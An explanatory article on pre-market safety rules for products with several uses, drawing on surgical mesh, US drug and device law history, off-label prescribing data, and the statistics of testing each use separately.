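# Safety Testing Required Before Sale, and Products With Several Uses

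## What a pre-market safety requirement is and why several uses complicate it

A pre-market safety requirement is a legal duty that a product's maker must meet before selling it, usually by testing the product and showing somebody the results. Governments impose such duties on the makers of medicines, medical devices, pesticides, industrial chemicals and aircraft, and in recent years some have extended them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems or debated doing so. Under these rules, a product is mostly judged in a stated use, but many products have several uses and can be acceptable in one and harmful in another.

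Surgical mesh, a netting that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, is such a product. Its uses include treating pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel sinks into the vagina. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered makers to stop selling mesh for prolapse repairs through the vagina, because it judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Surgeons still treat prolapse with mesh inserted through the abdomen, and the FDA regards the safety and effectiveness of that operation as well established, according to its advice page, *Pelvic Organ Prolapse (POP)*. The order also did not cover vaginal mesh for stress urinary incontinence (American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists [ACOG], 2025). In Cleveland Clinic's *FDA Recalls Transvaginal Mesh for Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, the president of a surgeons' association wrote that some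 news reports had missed this distinction, that the mesh itself was not defective, and that the FDA had stopped its sale for only some procedures.

### Five kinds of rule

Rules on product safety differ in who tests the product, who decides whether it may go on sale, and what happens if nobody decides.

| Rule | Who tests | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The maker, by methods the regulator accepts | The regulator | The product stays off the market |
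| Pre-market notification | The maker | The regulator, which may object or, under some laws, must clear the product | Sale goes ahead after a waiting period, or waits for clearance |
| Conformity assessment | The maker or an accredited outside body | Whoever carries out the assessment | The product stays off the market |
| Self-certification | The maker | The maker | Sale needs no outside decision, only the maker's certificate |
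| Liability after harm | Nobody has to | A court, after an injury | The product stays on sale |

Approval is the strictest of these. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a process in which a firm must run tests before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. A slow regulator therefore delays the product.

Under a pure notification rule, a company may sell its product if the regulator doesn't object in time. In the United States, for example, a company must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a new dietary ingredient, which FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* defines as one not marketed there before 15 October 1994. This duty applies to both manufacturers and distributors, as FDA's *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements* explains. After the 75 days, the company may sell the ingredient unless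 the FDA has intervened, even though the agency has not judged it safe.

In American device law, a "notification" is closer to approval, since the maker has to wait until the FDA clears it. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency, says the requirements rise with risk. Most class I devices, the least risky, need no review before sale. Most class II devices need a notification, and most class III devices need approval.

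In a conformity assessment, the maker or an accredited outside body checks the product against published requirements before sale, and no government official has to examine it. The European Union's AI Act requires these assessments for high-risk AI, and Carpenter and Ezell cite the Act as an example of an entry rule that is not approval regulation.

Self-certification also removes the outside check before sale. American car makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues no approval. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, officials buy new vehicles from dealers and send them to contractors for testing. A failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall. NHTSA interprets the law as allowing a maker to certify a vehicle that cannot be tested under the agency's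 procedures.

Liability works alongside any of these. A court decides after an injury whether the maker must pay, and the threat of a lawsuit may lead the maker to test even when no statute requires it. Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh* that the order against vaginal mesh came after thousands of patients had sued.

### The burden of proof and the regulator's two errors

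If the law only allows a product to be removed or buyers to be compensated after it goes on sale, the government or an injured buyer has to show that the product did harm, and the maker can keep selling it until they do. An approval rule moves the burden of proof to the maker, so missing evidence counts against the product. American drug law made this change in steps. The 1906 statute let the government inspect and remove medicines already on sale. In 1938, after a drug disaster, Congress added a safety review before sale, and in 1962 it required makers to show that a drug works.

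Vaginal mesh went through the same change much later. The FDA reclassified it as high risk in 2016 and required the two manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to apply for approval. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that the agency wanted evidence that repair with mesh worked better than repair without it. The companies did not supply enough, which was enough for the FDA to stop sales without having to prove that mesh had injured more women than it had helped.

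A lack of information does not always count against the maker, however. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a device with too little information available goes into class III if it supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk. A device with none of these features can stay in class I despite the same lack of information.

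A regulator that decides before sale can err by admitting a harmful product or keeping out a good one. Critics accused the FDA of both errors over surgical mesh. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Banning sales of surgical mesh* that manufacturers had three years to submit evidence, during which the mesh stayed on sale and women continued to be injured. Boston Scientific (2019) said the FDA's order would severely limit treatment options for women with prolapse. Both had a stake in the matter, and the company's complaint is weaker than it sounds because the abdominal operation and surgery without mesh remained available.

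With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter standard lets in fewer harmful products but shuts out more good ones. More testing can reduce both errors, but it takes money and time, and patients go without the product while it runs. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of approval to this testing and little to the agency's decision. Letting in a harmful product is also easier to notice than shutting out a good one. A woman injured by mesh can report it and sue, but a patient who would have done better with a device that never reached the market will probably never know.

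If a product has several uses, a single decision about the whole product can be wrong for some of them. Banning all mesh would have removed the mesh used for abdominal repair, and allowing all mesh would have kept the mesh for vaginal repair on sale. The FDA avoided this by deciding on each use separately, as it had in November 2011 with the cancer drug bevacizumab (Avastin). The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reports that the agency revoked the drug's approval for breast cancer but kept its approvals for certain colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers.

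### Intended use

A regulator that decides use by use needs to know what counts as a use. The central term is intended use, which means the purpose for which the maker offers a product, as its label, claims and design show. European Union law uses the term "intended purpose" instead. In a memorandum on what companies may say about unapproved uses, FDA (2017) defined pre-market review as a review of evidence that allows a product onto the market "for a specified intended use". Off-label use is a doctor's use of an approved drug or device for a purpose, patient group or dose that the approved label does not cover.

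For devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) ties intended use to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, oral statements, the product's design and the way the company distributes it can all be evidence of that intent, so a maker cannot escape review by labelling a device for a narrow use and selling it for a wider one. However, an approved device does not acquire a new intended use merely because the firm knows that doctors are using it off-label. Intended use can also change after the device leaves the maker, and a distributor who sells it for a different purpose has to supply labelling for that purpose.

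A product's benefits and risks depend on how it is used, so a regulator can weigh them only for a particular use. The device statute therefore requires the FDA to assess safety for particular persons, under the conditions of use on the label, by weighing probable benefit against probable injury. Abdominal mesh is "safe" only in this sense. It wears through the vaginal wall in a median of about 4% of patients within 23 months, based on published rates, and the FDA weighs that risk against the benefit that prolapse returns less often than after vaginal surgery without mesh.

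In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this reasoning extends. Terminally ill cancer patients wanted access to Laetrile, an unapproved substance related to a compound in fruit kernels, and an appeals court had held that "safe" and "effective" could not reasonably be applied to drugs for people who would die anyway. The justices unanimously disagreed. They reasoned that few drugs are free of risk for everyone in all circumstances, so a drug is safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk, including for dying patients. They added that a harmless substance becomes dangerous if a patient takes it in place of a treatment that works. In that case, the harm comes from what the patient takes the substance for.

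### The arithmetic of several uses

Testing every use separately is expensive because showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials. If testers try a product *n* times and see no failure, the true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

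Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it for *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations.

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is used. If the product has twenty different uses and each must meet the standard by itself, they need about 60,000 trials.

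Testers could pool the uses by spreading 3,000 trials over all twenty in proportion to how often people use the product in each way. If there were no failures, this would again give a bound of 1 in 1,000, but only on the average failure rate over all uses. A use that makes up 1% of the total would get only 30 trials, which would bound its own failure rate at about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). The two bounds are consistent because a use that fails 10% of the time and makes up 1% of the total adds only one failure per 1,000 trials to the average. A use of this size that fails 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting through its 30 trials without a failure. Testers would have to run 300,000 trials in all to collect 3,000 of that use by sampling ordinary use.

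Testing each use separately, however, can shut out good products. A product might fail once in 10,000 trials in each of its twenty uses, which is a tenth of the failure rate the standard allows. Each use would have about a 26% chance of showing at least one failure in 3,000 trials, and the chance that all twenty show none would be about 1 in 400. A regulator that required zero failures in every use would almost certainly reject the product. The usual remedy is to allow a failure and require more trials. After one failure, the number needed for the same bound rises to roughly 4,700.

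Averaging the bounds for separate uses also gives a needlessly high bound on the average risk. If twenty uses are each tested 3,000 times without a failure, the risk of each is bounded at 1 in 1,000. Together, those 60,000 trials bound the average risk at 1 in 20,000, if people make equal use of all twenty. The average of the separate bounds is still 1 in 1,000, twenty times higher than the data require. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies.

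All of this assumes independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, the conditions listed in O’Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Real tests can violate each of them. A regulator learns less about surgeons in general from a hundred operations by one skilled surgeon than from single operations by a hundred surgeons. A harm that takes two years to appear counts as a success in a six-month trial, and testers can only record failures they know to look for. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a use the maker did not foresee. When these conditions fail, the true risk can be well above 3/*n*.

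Evidence from one use carries over to another when the same cause would produce the failure in both. The surgeon's route for inserting mesh presumably does not affect whether it tears under a given load, so one set of tests can serve for both operations. The route does affect erosion, and the FDA found that mesh complications appeared less common after abdominal surgery. More generally, Carpenter and Ezell say that both the product and people's experience with it must be comparable enough to add together.

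A regulator can also give the other uses partial weight. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) presents the case for doing so openly, by building all the available information into a prior, the estimate a statistician starts from before seeing the new data. Suppose the regulator counts each of the 2,970 trials from the other nineteen uses as a tenth of a trial of the rare one. The 30 trials become 327, and the bound falls from 10% to about 0.9%, which is still nine times the target. The weight of one tenth is a judgement about how alike the uses are. It has to be based on pharmacology or engineering, because a run of clean trials in the common uses doesn't show how similar the rare use is to them.

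### What each regime has to settle

Any law that requires safety evidence before sale has to specify whether approval applies to a substance, a design, a finished article, or an article together with the claims on its label. It also has to specify which uses need evidence before sale. Responsibility for the remaining uses then falls on the maker, a later seller, a professional such as a doctor, or the person who gets hurt. Because makers revise their products and buyers find new uses for them, the law also needs a rule for when an old approval is no longer sufficient and the product must be tested again.

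## Prescription drugs: approved for one use, prescribed for others

Under American law, regulators approve a drug and its label together. A drug goes on sale for the uses its maker has tested, and doctors decide whether to prescribe it for others. Congress built this system in steps between 1906 and 1962.

### From labelling rules to proof that a drug works

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. It prohibited sellers from adulterating or misdescribing medicines but did not require them to test them for safety. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

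Sulfanilamide, an early drug against streptococcal infections, had been safe as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Many of the patients who took this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" were children with sore throats. The solvent caused kidney failure, and FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History* counts 107 deaths.

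The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had done all the harm. It seized the product on a technicality, because "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it. The active ingredient was a useful drug, so a safety rule had to cover the finished formulation and not only the substance in it.

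The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to show that a new drug was safe when used as its label directed. The maker filed an application and could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA refused the application or extended the review, to 180 days at most, so the process was closer to pre-market notification than to approval.

The 60-day rule still applied when Richardson-Merrell asked in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb malformations in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Most estimates put the number of affected children worldwide at 10,000 or more. The United States had few cases. Some of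 them came from tablets the company gave American doctors as an experiment, which the 1938 act allowed with almost no supervision.

Ballentine credits the 1938 safety review with this escape. The disaster abroad nevertheless led Congress to pass a pending bill, which became the Drug Amendments of 1962. Makers now had to show that a drug worked, not just that it was safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it. The amendments also tightened the rules on human trials and applied to drugs that the agency had let through since 1938. One company lost its approvals for products containing citrus bioflavonoid because it had no well-controlled studies of them, and in 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected its claim to an exemption.

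### What a producer must do now

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The submission must describe the trial's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests. Under the U.S. Code, the trial may begin 30 days after the submission unless the agency puts it on hold, though the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* calls this permission an approval.

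Trials then go through three phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and tests how the body handles the drug and at what dose side effects appear. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, and supplies most of the evidence for approval. The company can get the FDA's written agreement to the design of Phase III trials. Once testing has begun, the agency can change that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific issue emerges.

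The application for approval contains the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods, full reports of the studies, and the proposed label. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes a drug's label as a compilation of information for health professionals, based on the agency's analysis of the application. The label contains much more than the sticker on the bottle, including the conditions the drug treats (called indications), doses, and warnings.

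Under the statute, the FDA judges a drug's safety and effectiveness against its proposed label. The agency must refuse the drug if the tests do not show it to be safe under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the label, or if there is not "substantial evidence" that it will do what the label claims under those conditions. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. Although the definition uses the plural, the agency may accept a single such investigation if there is also confirmatory evidence. The FDA has 180 days to decide, or longer if the company agrees.

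Even a large set of trials can miss a rare side effect, and the results apply only to patients like those who took part. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale and can order further studies. It can withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe when used as labelled, or if the evidence no longer supports the claim that it works. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately and hold a hearing afterwards.

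To add a disease to the label, the company files a supplemental application with evidence that the drug works against it. The company can reuse some of the earlier safety evidence. For certain new indications, the U.S. Code lets the FDA rely on summaries of the clinical data if the agency already has acceptable data on the drug's safety. If the company runs new clinical trials for the supplement, then for three years the FDA may not use those trials to approve a rival's application for the same change.

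### Why doctors may go beyond the label and firms may not promote it

The statute forbids anyone to put an unapproved new drug into interstate commerce. A doctor who prescribes a drug that is already lawfully on sale does not do this, whatever the patient's disease. State medical boards and malpractice courts oversee that choice instead. (Pesticide law does the opposite and makes it unlawful for a user to depart from the label.)

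Some patients depend on off-label prescribing. As Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) explain in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, researchers have historically left children and pregnant women out of trials, so these patients may have no approved treatment. Other patients have tried the approved drugs without success.

Companies have less freedom because what they say about a drug helps determine its intended use. A company that promotes a blood-pressure drug for migraine is offering it for a use the FDA has not reviewed, and the label gives no adequate directions for that use. The law treats this as misbranding. The rule also protects the incentive to run trials. If approval for one disease allowed a company to advertise the drug for every other, it could test the drug on the cheapest disease to study and skip trials for the others. In 2018 AstraZeneca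 settled a case in which Texas accused it of promoting Seroquel for children when the label covered adults, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*.

Despite the ban on off-label promotion, companies may answer doctors' unprompted questions and, within limits, send them scientific articles on unapproved uses. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted a drug off-label, because it held that the First Amendment protects truthful speech about a lawful use. People who favour freer promotion argue that doctors will prescribe off-label anyway and are better off with the maker's data. But a company that can advertise a use without running trials has less reason to produce good data.

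A clinic can also advertise uses that a drug's maker cannot. The Congressional Research Service describes outpatient clinics that give ketamine, an anaesthetic, for depression and migraine, and says the FDA has not reviewed clinical data that could support the clinics' claims.

### How common off-label use is, and how much harm it does

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used a 2001 national survey of American doctors to compare the diagnosis for each prescription with the drug's label, for 160 commonly prescribed drugs. About 21% of uses, or roughly 150 million (95% confidence interval 127 to 173 million), were off-label. Of these, 73% (61% to 84%) had little or no scientific support, which is about 15% of all use of the drugs in the sample.

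The off-label share varied greatly by drug. It was highest, at 83%, for gabapentin, which was then an epilepsy drug. Among psychiatric drugs, only 4% of off-label use had strong support. The survey does not show what happened to the patients, and a use with little research behind it may still have helped them.

Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors used an electronic record that could store the reason for each prescription. The patients received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, and follow-up lasted until the end of 2010 at the latest. Healio (2015) reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. The study found 3,484 adverse events, and MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse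 events* describes these as cases in which an adverse event led a patient to stop a drug.

The rate was 19.7 events per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for on-label use, a difference of about one extra event for every 116 years of treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the risk was 44% higher off-label (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%). Compared with on-label use, the risk was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence and 10% higher for those with strong evidence (interval 12% lower to 38% higher).

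Eguale and colleagues describe this last group as having the same risk as on-label use, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that. The study also did not assign patients at random. People who receive a drug off-label may be sicker or may have failed on the approved treatments, and a doctor who is unsure of a drug may stop it sooner. Either could raise the off-label rate even if the use is no more dangerous. The study did not measure benefits. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the quality of evidence matters more than whether a use appears on the label.

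Healio's *In ambulatory care, 75% of pediatric off-label drugs used for unapproved conditions* (2019) reports that Hoon and colleagues found American doctors ordered at least one drug off-label in nearly 19% of children's visits over a ten-year period. About three quarters of the off-label orders were for a condition the label did not cover, so doctors were doing more than adjusting adult doses for children.

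Kadiyala and colleagues studied trazodone, which the FDA approved for depression in 1981. Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, and at least 85% were off-label, mostly for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against using it for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective. Spending on trazodone for insomnia reached about $195 million in 2019, roughly ten times the $19 million that Kadiyala and colleagues give as the typical cost of a trial for approval. No company has much reason to pay for a trial, because the drug is already generic and competitors would share the benefit of a good result. A company would also risk a bad result, which would destroy most of the sales.

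Some popular off-label uses turned out to be harmful when researchers tested them. Doctors had prescribed hormone therapy, approved for menopausal symptoms, to prevent heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer. Low-dose aspirin raised the risk of major bleeding in healthy older people without a net benefit. Tiagabine, approved as an add-on treatment for partial epilepsy, caused seizures when patients took it as their only or main treatment. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* notes that the off-label share of tiagabine use rose from 20% in 1998 to 94% in 2004.

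Known risks do not necessarily stop off-label prescribing either. Antipsychotics raise the risk of fracture, stroke and early death in older people with dementia, yet NEJM Clinician reports that the share of Americans aged 65 and over who received one rose from 2.7% in 2015 to 4% in 2024. Those figures include prescriptions for approved uses.

Researchers also struggle to tell which use of a drug caused harm, because the large American insurance databases do not link a prescription to the condition it was for. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) instead used a household survey with 1.6 million prescriptions and compared it with label information covering 9,872 pairs of drug and indication. The number of pairs gives a rough idea of how many separate judgements are needed to approve drugs by use.

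### Approval by tumour marker

An indication can be defined by a biological marker instead of a particular disease. In May 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab (Keytruda), which helps the immune system attack cancer, for solid tumours with a particular genetic fault, wherever in the body they began. It was the agency's first cancer approval based on a marker the tumours shared instead of the organ where they started.

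The fault disables mismatch repair, the process cells use to correct copying errors in their DNA. Tumours that lack it accumulate mutations and make many abnormal proteins, which the immune system can recognise. This gave the FDA a biological reason to expect similar results in different organs.

The evidence came from 149 patients in five trials without control groups. Ninety had colorectal cancer, and 59 had one of 14 other cancers. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 39.6% of patients (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 47.9%). The rate was 36% for colorectal cancer and 46% for the other cancers. Most of these responses lasted at least six months.

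The 59 patients had 14 types of cancer, an average of about four patients per type. Even if none of four patients with one type had responded, the true response rate for that type could have been as high as 53%, so the trials could not show separately that the drug worked in each cancer. The approval relied on pooling the results across cancers, which was reasonable only if response depended more on the marker than on the organ where the cancer began.

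The FDA limited the risk in several ways. It approved the drug for patients whose cancer had progressed after treatment and who had no satisfactory alternative, and it required further trials. The label also stated that safety and effectiveness had not been established for children with brain or spinal cancers. In 2023, the agency granted full approval based on data from 504 patients, about a third of whom had responded.

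The same reasoning can fail with another marker, a mutation called BRAF V600E. The drug vemurafenib shrinks about half of melanomas with this mutation. But in *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib in Patients With Metastatic BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (Kopetz et al., 2015), only one of 21 patients responded to the drug. Colorectal cancer cells can activate another growth signal when it blocks BRAF.

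### Generic drugs with partial labels

A generic maker can get approval for fewer uses than the original drug has, even though both drugs contain the same active ingredient. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) explains how. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the generic maker must show that its product is equivalent to the original but does not have to repeat the clinical trials. Its label must normally match the original's, but if a patent still covers one of the uses, the maker can leave that use out and sell the drug for the others under what lawyers call a skinny label.

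When a generic drug's label leaves out a use that the FDA has reviewed and approved for the original, that use is off-label for the generic. Off-label uses are therefore not always untested.

Doctors and pharmacists may still supply the generic for the patented use, and the patent's owner can sue the generic maker for encouraging them to do so. This happened with Vascepa, a drug derived from fish oil. The FDA approved it in 2012 for severe hypertriglyceridemia, a very high level of certain fats in the blood. In 2019 the agency added a more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in patients with raised levels of these fats who already take statins. Hikma defeated the patents on the first use and in 2020 won approval for a generic labeled only for that use.

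Amarin, which makes Vascepa, sued Hikma. It pointed out that Hikma had called its product "generic Vascepa", had cited sales figures covering both uses, and had not warned doctors against the second use. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it because a doctor could read the label and press releases together as encouragement to prescribe the generic for any approved use.

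In June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the question was whether Hikma had actively encouraged the patented use, "not merely whether doctors could plausibly read the alleged statements as instructions to infringe" (quoted in The Irish Times, *US supreme court backs generic drugmaker over Irish-American firm in patent case*, 2026). The law required Hikma's label to match Amarin's apart from the omitted use, and calling the product a generic equivalent was truthful and normal in the industry.

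The Congressional Research Service expects that the ruling could bring generics to market earlier and lower prices, but it may also discourage companies from following Amarin in researching new uses for existing drugs. A company that pays for a trial of a second use may lose much of the return if pharmacies can supply a cheaper generic for that use. The ruling may therefore add to the kind of evidence shortage that Kadiyala and colleagues found with trazodone.

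### Does approval keep good drugs away from patients?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before, fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate that the number would have stayed roughly the same without the amendments. He then used sales to estimate what patients gained from new drugs and what they wasted on ineffective ones. By his estimate, the loss of useful drugs far outweighed the savings from buying fewer ineffective ones, and the net cost to patients was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

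One reply is that the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962 and also fell abroad. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Between the start and the end of the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules for most of the period. They concluded that the 1962 amendments had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. This supports Peltzman's view that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, but suggests that much of the decline had other causes.

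Critics also questioned his use of sales to measure value, because it assumes that doctors soon learn which drugs work. The FDA's review of products approved between 1938 and 1962 gives reason to doubt that assumption. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. The history of hormone therapy also gives reason for doubt. In addition, a simple count of new drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a major advance.

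Thalidomide is weaker support for the 1962 amendments than it appears, because the safety review required since 1938 had already kept the drug off the American market. The amendments' main change was to require proof of effectiveness.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed in 1973 that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a delay that came to be called the drug lag. He later argued that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save thousands of American lives a year. The drug helped some patients, but by then British doctors were finding that it could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker soon withdrew it from general use.

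In 1992, Congress tried to shorten the wait by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The comparison suggests that rushing a decision makes later safety problems more likely, although it does not show that fast reviews are generally worse.

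The economist Alexander Tabarrok argued in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000) that because doctors already prescribe drugs for second uses without the FDA's judgement on whether they work, the law could stop requiring that judgement for the first use as well. But a drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review and at least one test of effectiveness, which a wholly new drug would not have. The higher rate of harm that Eguale and colleagues found where evidence was weak also counts against relying on doctors alone.

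### Why the best threshold differs by disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated that the FDA's standard can be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Much of the argument over delay treats it as one or the other overall. By convention, a trial succeeds if a drug with no effect would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing a result at least as good.

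A simplified version of the calculation shows why one threshold cannot suit every disease. Suppose a drug either has no effect or has a known useful effect. The trial gives a score *z* that averages 0 if the drug is useless and *d* if it works, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Let *r* be the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of rejecting a good one, with each harm first multiplied by how likely that kind of drug is. The regulator does least harm overall by approving when *z* is above

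*d*/2 + ln(*r*)/*d*.

A typical trial has *d* of about 2.8, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug when the threshold is 2.5%. If the two errors are equally bad, and effective and useless drugs are equally likely, *r* is 1 and the best cut-off is 1.4. A useless drug then has an 8% chance of approval. If wrongly approving a drug is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the cut-off rises to almost 2 and that chance falls to 2.4%, close to the conventional 2.5%. If wrongly rejecting is five times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.8 and the chance rises to about 20%.

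Isakov and colleagues estimated the harms from data on the burden of different diseases, and chose the trial size and the threshold together. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the conventional threshold.

These numbers depend on how one values each kind of error. Counting the harm to patients who take an ineffective drug instead of one that works, as the Supreme Court did with Laetrile, would lower the figure for pancreatic cancer. But the two results are so far apart that moderate changes in the inputs would probably not eliminate the difference. Because the FDA decides each indication separately, it can accept weaker evidence for a deadly disease than for a mild one, even for the same drug. A regulator that made one decision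 for all of a drug's uses would have to apply a threshold too strict for some or too lax for others.

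## Medical devices: general tools and specific treatments

A drug's label lists the conditions the drug treats, but many medical devices are tools that surgeons can use to treat many diseases. In the United States, a maker can often sell such a tool for a general function, such as cutting tissue, without testing it for each disease. The FDA may require separate evidence if the maker claims a more specific use.

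### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 amendments

Under the 1938 act, the FDA could act against adulterated or misbranded devices but had no control over which new ones went on sale. In 1969 the Supreme Court partly filled the gap by counting as a drug a disc that laboratories used to find out which antibiotics would work on a sample of bacteria. The disc never touched a patient. Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, says in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010) that after the ruling, either the FDA would regulate important devices as drugs or Congress would have to pass a law for them.

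The Nixon administration asked a committee under Theodore Cooper, the head of a federal heart research institute, to study the problem. The committee linked devices to 10,000 injuries over ten years, 731 of them fatal, according to *The FDA*, a textbook chapter. Most of the problems involved artificial heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives. In September 1970 the committee recommended sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation they needed.

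The best-known injuries came from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1970 as safe and effective. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), many users became pregnant or developed serious infections, and a few died. Tarver (2026), head of the FDA's device centre, writes in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that these injuries spurred interest in legislation. However, the trade magazine MD+DI points out that no single disaster produced the law, and that the controversy broke out late in the drafting. The Shield had little influence on the three classes, since Cooper's committee proposed them in 1970, the year the device went on sale. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976.

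### Three classes and three routes to market

Class I devices must meet only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards and particular tests. A new device goes automatically into class III, which requires pre-market approval, and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device that does not need approval (Federal Register, 2026).

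To win approval, the maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, which usually means clinical trials. Congress could not take all existing devices off the market while the FDA reviewed them, so it let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on sale. It also allowed new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to them, because otherwise the makers of the old devices would have had a monopoly while competitors waited for approval.

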